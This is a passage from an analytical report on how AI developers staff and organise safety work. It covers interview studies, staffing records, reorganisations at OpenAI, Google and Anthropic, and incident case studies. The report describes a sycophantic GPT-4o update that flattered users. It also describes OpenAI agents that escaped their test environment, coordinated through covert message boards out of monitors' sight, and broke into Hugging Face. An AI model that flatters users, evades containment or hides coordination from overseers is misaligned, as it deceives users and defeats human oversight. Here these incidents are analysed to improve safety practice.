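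| Encouraging empathy | Developers think about deadlines and technical results unless the social consequences affect them personally | Opinion |
| Addressing discrimination | A team without racial diversity may be slow to notice that a vision system misreads dark-skinned people | Opinion |
| Making decisions more inclusive | Planning to include people with reduced mobility or visible conditions in the team led to fairer training data | Event |
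| Combining expertise | The team revised a dataset to include people with vitiligo and other visible skin conditions | Event |
| Guarding against bias | Ethics reviews risk becoming superficial if the reviewers are too alike | Opinion |

The events are better evidence than the opinions because they suggest how a concern gets raised. Someone who resembles the intended users notices that the team is designing for a different kind of person, and says so while the team can still change the design. One participant thought that without deaf colleagues the team would have spent a lot of effort and money trying to understand the problem.

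The researchers studied only what people said and did not measure the systems described. They could, for example, have tested a model on people with vitiligo before and after its developers revised the dataset. They also had no uniform team for comparison, and such a team might have learned the same things by testing its product on a wider range of users.

No participant described conflict or any other drawback of diversity. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that people may have given socially acceptable answers, because the interviewers knew who they were and the questions were about reducing bias, which almost everyone favours. The researchers asked some participants to check the six themes, but this could confirm only that the themes matched their views. The reported figures are also inconsistent, because at most 12 interviews of 23 to 42 minutes each would fit in the 4 hours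 and 49 minutes of recordings.

In the clearest examples, a colleague knew from experience what the product's users needed. That kind of experience is harder to apply to alignment in general. Growing up deaf, or belonging to any other group, doesn't teach anyone how to tell when a model is hiding what it is doing. The closest equivalent is probably professional experience of investigating deception, in models or in people.

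### How concerns get lost

Earlier interviews with staff responsible for AI ethics give a much less positive picture. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examines how companies organise this work, using interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies.

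Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed said that product teams were friendly and willing to help. But the teams often consulted them only after training a model, shortly before its release. Advice could change a product's direction while the team was still choosing what to build, but the same advice a few weeks before launch meant a delay. Bringing in a reviewer earlier can therefore make managers more likely to act on the advice, even if the reviewer finds the same problems.

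Specialists also had to explain their concerns in terms their colleagues used. Rakova and colleagues found that project managers described responsible AI in terms of product life cycles, while lawyers spoke of governance guidelines. One person told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This approach may win cooperation, but it helps little when the safest choice is a worse product or none at all. When another participant recommended tools for comparing a model's performance across demographic groups, engineers asked him whether the target was 80 or 85 per cent, a kind of question that often had no clear answer.

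Much of the work depended on goodwill. Eleven of the 26 people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed did it on top of their official jobs, and some volunteers struggled to get credit for it in performance reviews. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed. Specialists without formal authority had to ask engineers for help, but not too often, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they had built. An intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had three bosses in three months.

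Some specialists stopped working with teams that showed no interest, to focus on those that did. This is a sensible way for one person to get something done, but it may leave the least careful teams with the least scrutiny. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and had never noticed an ethical problem around a launch. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms, including in his part of the business.

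Managers judged product teams by measures such as revenue and the number of monthly users. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said that no available measure captured the value of their own work, and some considered misleading measures a bigger threat than missing ones. An intern had to find evidence that a company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it. He never saw such concrete evidence, so the company kept the feature as it was. A safety team would face the same difficulty if it had to prove that a rare failure would cost more than a late release.

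Fear may also have kept people quiet. Participants in the study by Rakova and colleagues said that coworkers could treat responsible AI as a "taboo topic". One man had started the work on AI ethics at his company, but left because he expected to discover a serious problem near a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed thought that people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure, and one woman of colour said she often felt obliged to speak up. If so, a company that hires such people to notice harms but does nothing to protect them puts much of the risk on the staff least able to bear it.

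These accounts mainly concern the last two steps in fixing a flaw, which are raising it and acting on it. They suggest that a mix of disciplines does not remove the obstacles to these steps. Of the people in the study by Rakova and colleagues, ten had a background in social science, eight in computer science, seven in law and policy, and one in economics. The group was as varied as most advice on team composition recommends, yet its members still struggled to be heard. The study had no comparison group, so engineers alone might have fared better or worse. At a workshop on the early findings, participants recommended veto powers at several levels of a company, which would change who has authority over decisions rather than who is on the team.

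The samples probably exaggerate the difficulties. Ali and colleagues told participants that they were interested in barriers and challenges, so participants described them. Similarly, when de Souza Santos and colleagues asked people about reducing bias, they described benefits. Many of the more than 150 people Ali and colleagues approached declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the study may have missed people with worse experiences as well as people with no complaints. Both studies mostly concerned fairness and accountability, and neither set out to examine alignment work at frontier developers, where specialists may have more standing.

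### Who writes about AI and society

Publication records avoid some of these problems because researchers can count papers without asking anyone for an opinion. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) analysed 101,919 papers posted to a public repository between 2014 and 2024. The papers came from four fields: artificial intelligence, computer vision, computational linguistics, and computers and society.

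The researchers determined each author's discipline by looking up their publications in a database that labels papers by field. They grouped the fields into computer science and engineering, natural sciences and medicine, and social sciences and humanities. An author with at least 90 per cent of their papers in one group received that label, and anyone else received two. A team counted as computer-science-only if every member had only the computer science and engineering label. One author with 85 per cent of their papers in computer science and 15 per cent in sociology would therefore make the team interdisciplinary.

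The researchers then trained a program on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise "societal" sentences, which mention ethical values such as fairness and safety or public issues such as health and misinformation. They applied it to abstracts, introductions and conclusions. The first column below shows the average share of societal sentences in a team's papers, and the other two show how much of the year's total each kind of team wrote. The totals for other mixed teams come from subtraction.

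| Team | Societal sentences per paper | Share of all societal sentences, 2014 | Share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science only | 7.8% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| With social scientists or humanists, but no natural scientists | 20.9% | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Other mixed teams | 12.5% to 13.2% | 25.3% | 25.0% |

Teams with social scientists devoted the largest share of their papers to society. Their lead over computer-science-only teams fell from 13.1 percentage points to 5.6 after Markus and colleagues allowed for year, field, team size and length of paper. It fell to 2.6 when they required only 75 per cent of an author's papers to be in one group for the author to count as single-discipline. The discipline labels may also be partly circular, because a computer scientist who often writes about elections could be labelled a social scientist for that reason.

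Computer-science-only teams increased their share of societal sentences by 22 points over the decade, almost exactly what teams with social scientists lost. Their share of all papers showed no significant trend and seems to have stayed near three quarters, so it does not explain the increase. (The text gives this figure for interdisciplinary teams, but a caption says that computer-science-only teams were the majority throughout.) If the share was three quarters in both years, the average computer-science-only paper had about a third as many societal sentences as the average interdisciplinary paper in 2014, and about four fifths as many in 2024.

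Despite their much smaller share, social scientists' teams wrote more societal sentences in 2024 than in 2014 if the total number of such sentences grew more than about sevenfold. The count may also miss some social scientists. Markus and colleagues suggest that people who combine social science with computer science may publish mainly in computer science, so a team could have the knowledge of several disciplines and still count as having one. Their other explanations are that conferences now ask authors to discuss social impact, and that the field has moved from basic methods towards applications.

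These results contradict the claim that only mixed teams will take up social questions, but they are little evidence of whether computer scientists answer those questions well. The study counts a paper as societal if it improves the reading of medical scans or merely uses political posts as data. Markus and colleagues also cite earlier research in which authors treated statements about social impact as a formality. The study did not separate work on alignment from the rest, and the repository leaves out much of what companies do in private. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile, since the paper reports that 26 per cent of all sentences were societal although no kind of team averaged more than 20.9 per cent.

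### Safety and ethics researchers

Adding a second kind of specialist may be harder when the two kinds rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for a divide between people who study safety (including deceptive models and loss of control) and people who study ethics (including unfairness and accountability). They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5 per cent of these contained both safety and ethics keywords.

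Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of co-author ties were between people on the same side. With two camps of roughly equal size, random pairing would give about 50 per cent. Some of the excess comes from the method, because Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, which makes them more likely to get the same label.

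The division is also less sharp than it appears from the figure, because 51 per cent of these authors had used keywords from both lists. Someone who has written only about safety cannot have co-authored a paper with someone who has written only about ethics. The 17 per cent of ties that cross the divide must therefore involve authors who had written about both and whom the calculation assigned to one side.

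Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest routes between the two groups. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the way co-authorship networks are built. Better evidence of separation is that 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent under shuffled labels, a real but modest difference.

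The divide between safety and ethics research concerns priorities as much as knowledge. Critics of safety research argue that it diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms towards catastrophes that may never happen. Critics of ethics research reply that its recommendations are often too general for an engineer to build into a model. In Harrison and Klein's terms, a team that recruits from both camps gains variety but also separation. Its members may notice different flaws and then disagree about which to spend time on.

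Co-authorship shows who writes papers together, not who reads whose work or who shares an office. A company could employ both kinds of researcher on one project and publish nothing about it.

### What alignment researchers think of their own field

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers in early 2024. More than 55 per cent agreed that alignment should be a more multidisciplinary field. Most respondents were under 30, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, and only four people called themselves conservative.

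The respondents generally did not think that existing research was on course to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. In written answers, several asked for collaboration with cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists. This matches the theoretical argument for variety, that a group gains most from people who look for solutions where the others do not. But the respondents were expressing a hope, and the survey had no question on whether those who had worked with psychologists had made more progress.

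AE Studio recruited almost everyone through posts on two online forums, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Researchers who never visit those forums are probably missing from the sample, and they may have the least typical backgrounds. AE Studio also has a stake in the results, because it works on what it calls neglected approaches to alignment and interpreted the results as support for them.

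There is some evidence that this way of recruiting can mislead. AE Studio ran a companion survey of about 250 people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and reported that respondents considered AI risk less promising than animal welfare. In a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher with much larger samples called this overstated and said they had found animal welfare well behind AI risk. The alignment survey has not been checked against larger samples in this way.

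Women in the survey were more likely than men to want a multidisciplinary field, and slightly less likely to think that alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics or a similar field. AE Studio took this as a reason to recruit more women. But only about a dozen respondents were women, so the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, and smaller ones may be due to chance.

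AE Studio also asked the researchers to predict one another's answers. They expected their colleagues to be lukewarm about a more multidisciplinary field, but most of them underestimated the support for it. The head of an alignment team who wants to hire a psychologist but assumes the staff would object may find that many of them would welcome one and had also expected their colleagues to object.

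## Company records: safety teams formed, moved and dissolved

Company announcements and press reports are better evidence of what managers have done with their safety staff than surveys of alignment researchers, which record the colleagues those researchers would like to have. These records are incomplete because reporters hear when a company closes a named team with a well-known head, but seldom when an engineer goes back to product work.

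### How many people work on safety

No major developer seems to publish a regular count of its safety, alignment or security staff. The best available figures cover single teams or transfers. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) put Google's AI responsibility team at roughly 90 people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the number of product engineers the company temporarily moved to other work, and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports a later transfer. The best-known estimate for OpenAI is the one Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, gave *Fortune* in August 2024.

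| Company | Date | Number | Who they were | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024 | About 16, down from about 30 | Staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI | Kokotajlo |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | 6 or 7 | Mission Alignment team | Press reports |
| Google | August 2026 | About 90 | Responsibility team | DIGITIMES |
| Anthropic | Spring 2026 | About 150 | Product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | Anthropic |
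| Anthropic | November 2026 | Dozens, then more than 100 others | Staff moved to safety and security projects | Anthropic, as Mathur reported |

Readers cannot use this table to rank the companies. Google's figure covers one team, while Anthropic's figures leave out the people who already worked on alignment and security. Some of the engineers Anthropic moved in the spring may have moved again in November, so adding its two figures could count them twice. The table also omits the 170 clinicians who advised OpenAI on mental health, a larger group than any single team listed.

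Even the share of a company's staff is uncertain. Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). 150 people would be about 6.5 per cent of that total, but the headcount more than doubled within months, so the true share was probably lower by the spring.

There seems to be no reliable count of security staff at any of the main developers, and no count of safety staff at Meta or xAI. In 2025 Anthropic said it would build an in-house security team and seek expertise in incident response and in long-running attacks by skilled groups, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. It is unclear how many people it then hired.

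A company that published a headcount would also need to define who counts as safety staff. Suppose that 100 engineers at a company each spend a tenth of their time on safety. The company could report 100 safety staff, the equivalent of 10 full-time staff, or none, if it counted only people with "safety" in their job title. A rival with a separate team of ten would report ten under any of these definitions. Headcounts are therefore least reliable for companies that spread safety work across other teams.

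### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the work over the four years.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. The company said it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its other research. That month, *Fortune* cited people familiar with the team who said it had never received close to the promised share of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products".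 There seem to be no published figures for how much computing power the team received.

The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total capacity later tripled, that amount would be less than 7 per cent of the new total. Researchers who study large models can do little without computing power, so the team's headcount would have been a poor measure of how much alignment work OpenAI was funding.

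Some of the expertise OpenAI lost went to a competitor. By November 2025 Leike was leading alignment science at Anthropic, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). A move like this weakens the first company's staff, but the industry may lose little expertise.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams.

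OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam in September 2024. By February 2026 it had reassigned the team's six or seven members, describing the change as routine reorganisation. According to OpenAI, the team's job was to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. If so, its work was quite different from technical alignment research, despite its name, and closing it is weak evidence that OpenAI was doing less of that research.

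In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who received the new title of Vice President of Research and Safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, made the change in a memo described by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan counted the reorganisation as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

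The next change is disputed. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The team assessed models for catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams had reportedly taken over subjects such as biological and cyber risks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, OpenAI called the change part of a "streamlining process" ahead of its public share sale.

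OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The spokesperson added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The company gave ETV Bharat the same answer (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). As of 18 August, the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story.

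As Constantin pointed out, both sides agree that senior staff are now responsible for separate subjects. They disagree about whether those people still make up a team. Constantin objected that no single team any longer "holds the whole picture", which could matter for a risk that crosses subjects, such as a model that improves itself and also finds new ways to attack networks. Jain could still put the picture together if all the leaders report to her. Outsiders would learn more from knowing who writes the combined assessment of each model, and whether that person can delay a release, than from knowing whether the senior staff still count as a team.

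According to Constantin, nobody appears to have lost a job in the change, although Engadget referred to staff cuts. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. If Constantin and Adnkronos are right, OpenAI kept the same specialists and changed only their duties and reporting lines.

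Adnkronos argued that the series of closures is hard to see as coincidence. But OpenAI was also reorganising work unrelated to safety. It had closed its video app, Sora, and ETV Bharat listed a chief revenue officer and a chief operating officer among recent departures. To show that safety staff were affected more than others, a researcher would need to know how many of OpenAI's teams closed overall in the same period. Even so, the interviews with responsible-AI staff suggest that frequent reorganisations can weaken safety work.

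### Google's responsibility team

While OpenAI was moving safety staff closer to its researchers, Google planned to move some of its safety staff out of Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. DIGITIMES reported in August 2026 that the responsibility team would join Google's global affairs organisation, which also handles public policy and lobbying, in early September. The team's specialists assess the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to a Russian-language news item, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026). Google said it was making the move to bring its safety and responsibility teams together.

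Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cyber threats in new models, according to DIGITIMES. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions a fear of losing access. Someone who works beside the engineers may hear about a surprising test result the same day, while someone elsewhere in the company may have to wait for a formal report.

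The move takes the team out from under the people who build the models, but the team could still lack independence, as the employees fear, because a manager responsible for lobbying has a reason to prefer findings that reassure governments. But that manager may have no release date to meet, and may know better than a research director what regulators will require. The reports do not establish who at Google can stop a release on the team's advice, which matters more than which department the team belongs to.

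### Anthropic's transfers

Anthropic moved engineers who were not security specialists into security work. In early April 2026, its security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. Anthropic said its exposure was growing faster than its defences because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and older access controls were no longer adequate for its use of autonomous agents.

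About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and the product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

Product engineers may lack the security experience that was associated with safer code in Chromium, but they know the systems they built. That knowledge helps with tasks such as retiring old configurations and making internal services verify one another's identity. Anthropic's security team chose the goal, and a much larger number of non-specialists worked towards it.

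The effort also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data. A company can therefore assign more people to security while reducing the number who could leak its most valuable files.

Anthropic acknowledged that the work of the 150 reassigned people had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, where the incidents it disclosed in July had occurred. The reassignment therefore did little to reduce the risk from those evaluations.

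Anthropic announced another transfer in November. It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from model training and the teams that run finished models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were to follow. According to Mathur, the company also delayed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted this and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard before training began.

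Such transfers rest on a belief that extra effort can reduce the risks of AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that these risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to assume that operational excellence and moderate caution are enough. He agreed that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considered even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming.

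The disagreement affects how much a company should expect from more staff. A hundred engineers can close more known security holes than ten can. But if nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable model reliably follow its developers' intentions, a hundred engineers from other teams may make little progress on that problem, though they could build better tests.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, also criticised the company when he left in February 2026. In a farewell post quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation. The remark is too general to tie to a particular decision, but it is a reason to doubt that staff numbers alone show a company's priorities.

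### Embedded staff or a separate team

Companies can embed safety staff in the teams that build models or put them in a team of their own. Embedded staff can object while a design is still easy to change. They also know the model better and can learn what their colleagues have changed without requesting a meeting. Embedding addresses a common complaint in the interviews with responsible-AI staff, that product teams consulted them only shortly before a release.

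Embedding a safety specialist in a development team can also make it harder for them to object, because the manager who decides their promotion may have a release date to meet. The specialist can gradually move into ordinary development work, and the safety post can disappear without an announcement.

A separate team has a head who can take a warning to senior executives and whose resignation outsiders will notice. Leike's resignation drew attention to his team's lack of computing power, but by then the team had apparently gone without it for months. A visible leader may therefore make neglect easier to detect without having the authority to prevent it.

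We can compare the two designs by the chances that someone notices a flaw, raises it and gets a manager to act. All the numbers below are invented.

| Design | Noticed | Raised | Acted on | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded staff | 70% | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| Embedded staff under pressure to meet deadlines | 70% | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Separate team | 40% | 80% | 60% | 19% |
| Separate team with less access to models | 20% | 80% | 60% | 10% |

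With these numbers, the two designs do about equally well, and each loses half its value if its particular weakness gets worse. The second row corresponds to a worry about putting safety under a research leader, as OpenAI did, and the fourth to the worry of some Google employees. A company with both kinds of staff would fix about 35 per cent of flaws if the two groups caught flaws independently, but it would need more people, and the gain would shrink if both groups missed the same flaws.

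Anthropic has a separate Alignment team but also involves staff from other departments in safety work. The Alignment team develops training methods, tests the models and investigates unintended actions. Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, that many of the goals need people in different departments to coordinate across reporting lines.

By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its reviewers could check them. These are tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards, and a badly designed one can teach it to cheat. In April Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month. The people responsible for each environment had to test and fix it, while central teams rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before further use.

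During the freeze, Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of its environments. The environments' owners were well placed to fix them, and a central check made it harder for an owner to approve faulty work. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

None of the three companies seems to have published an outcome measured the same way before and after its reorganisation. Anthropic did not give a comparable share of faulty environments from before the freeze, and it changed its staffing, access rules and training checks during the same months. Mathur reported that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues by November. But Amodei said AI tools were typically finding issues on this scale across the industry, so the tools may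 explain the number better than the extra staff.

OpenAI's record has a similar gap. The break-in at Hugging Face happened before the reported end of the Preparedness team, so the team's closure cannot have caused it. The break-in also doesn't prove that the team was useless, because nobody knows how many failures it prevented. A company could learn more by recording how long each safety warning takes to lead to a fix and how often managers overrule warnings, then comparing these figures before and after a reorganisation. It would still have to allow for changes in its models.

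### Evaluators from outside

Companies are also trying to combine an insider's knowledge with an outsider's independence. According to Amodei, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who come from other organisations and get access similar to an employee's. They can examine a model closely without depending on the developer for promotion, though they still depend on it for access. Each evaluator may also add to the number of people who could leak secrets.

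A dispute at OpenAI shows how these aims can conflict. In October 2026 the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers said in their letter that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

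OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). The public evidence does not show which account is correct.

The researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if the company's account is correct, because staff who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator have a reason to say less. Written rules on what safety staff may share, and with whom, would protect both the staff and the company's secrets.

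## Incident reports: what happened when specialists were present, and when they were few

Unlike staff numbers, incident reports can show what a company's safety staff do when something goes wrong, because investigators reconstruct who knew about a danger and when. Four questions apply to every case: who was there, what they noticed, who decided, and what followed. Most reports on AI incidents come from the companies responsible, so the answers often depend on what a company chose to disclose.

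### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints, and the forecast was far below their recommended minimum of 53°F (12°C). NASA launched anyway. Hot gas escaped through a joint, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

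The specialists who understood the seals joined the discussion and identified the danger. NASA managers questioned their data and asked for a reassessment. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, later testified that his colleagues in Utah asked for about five minutes to confer privately and took about half an hour. They returned and said that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive, so they recommended a launch.

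According to the *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it, or that its engineers still objected. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. The engineers had raised the problem only with people who did not pass it on. In a large organisation, a warning may have to get through several managers before it reaches someone with the authority to act.

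The burden of proof also mattered. Engineers testified that they felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas NASA normally expected them to prove it was safe. Inconclusive evidence would delay a launch under NASA's normal rule but allow it under the one the engineers described.

Someone with more statistical training might have made the evidence more persuasive. The managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage. One of these had taken place at 75°F (24°C), so the damage seemed unrelated to cold. Anyone on the call could have included the undamaged flights in the comparison, but nobody did. When the commission included them, it found that all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged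 ones would be about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission could choose its dividing line after seeing the data.

In its chapter "The Silent Safety Program", the Rogers Commission found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion before the Challenger launch. It also found that staff cuts had weakened NASA's safety work, and that some safety offices reported to the organisations they were meant to check. This is the clearest case in which investigators named a shortage of safety staff as a problem, although they could not show that a safety representative would have stopped the launch.

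Scholars have disputed the commission's emphasis on poor communication. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses the work of the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who argued that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal because earlier shuttles had returned safely. If she is right, better communication on the evening before the launch would have solved only part of the problem. The specialists found it hard to challenge a standard of acceptable risk that they had helped to set, and an outsider might have questioned it sooner.

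### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had people test an update to GPT-4o by hand before releasing it on 25 April 2025. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the testers as experienced model designers who knew the company's written rules for model behaviour well. Some said the new model "felt" slightly off. But they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the pre-release checks.

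However, the model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI considered holding the update back on the testers' judgement alone, but released it because of the users' response. It later called this decision "the wrong call" and did not name the people who made it.

Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the people who had used the model. The AI newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic. Models often seem odd during development, and testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad, so relying on their impressions feels risky.

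Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious flaw, and that testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 sound ones. Of the 35 updates that made them uneasy, 8, or 23 per cent, would have a serious flaw. Cancelling all 35 would discard 27 sound updates. Delaying each for a few days while someone worked out what felt wrong would do much less harm.

The favourable trial was also weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers, and then judged the trial partly by the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore do well. The testers used a different standard and noticed something the ratings had not shown.

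A psychologist might have identified what made the testers uneasy and suggested how to measure it. OpenAI said that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus at the time, and the clinicians who helped it improve such answers worked on a model released about five months later. But a psychologist could also have been overruled because the numbers were favourable. OpenAI addressed both possibilities by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when the only evidence was people's judgement.

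### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software store as a message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should have had no access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test who were using the same message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

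The software store failed on 4 July, and the next day security staff found that someone or something had taken control of it. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about. But OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had built another message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

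Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff did not find evidence that their own agents were responsible until 20 July.

OpenAI's specialists were like the groups in hidden-profile experiments. One team had seen agents communicating without permission, and another was dealing with a compromised server. The second team could fix the server without recognising that the agents were working together and would probably try again. Hiring another security engineer for the response would have helped only if that engineer knew, or thought to ask, what the first team had seen.

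In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does not fit neatly into existing categories of safety or security incident. The company wrote that recognising it can require people from alignment, safety, security and model training. This is a direct argument for mixing disciplines in incident response teams, but it is based on a company's review of one failure, with no comparison between mixed and uniform teams.

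OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must respond and who can stop a test or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas in June staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

Whether to pause a test depends on the possible losses as well as the chance of a break-in. If pausing loses one day of work, and a break-in does as much damage as losing 100 days, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in exceeds 1 per cent. An on-call engineer who waits until a break-in seems likely will wait too long. These figures are invented, but someone needs to estimate the real ones before an alert arrives, because an engineer who has to justify every lost day of research may set the threshold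 too high.

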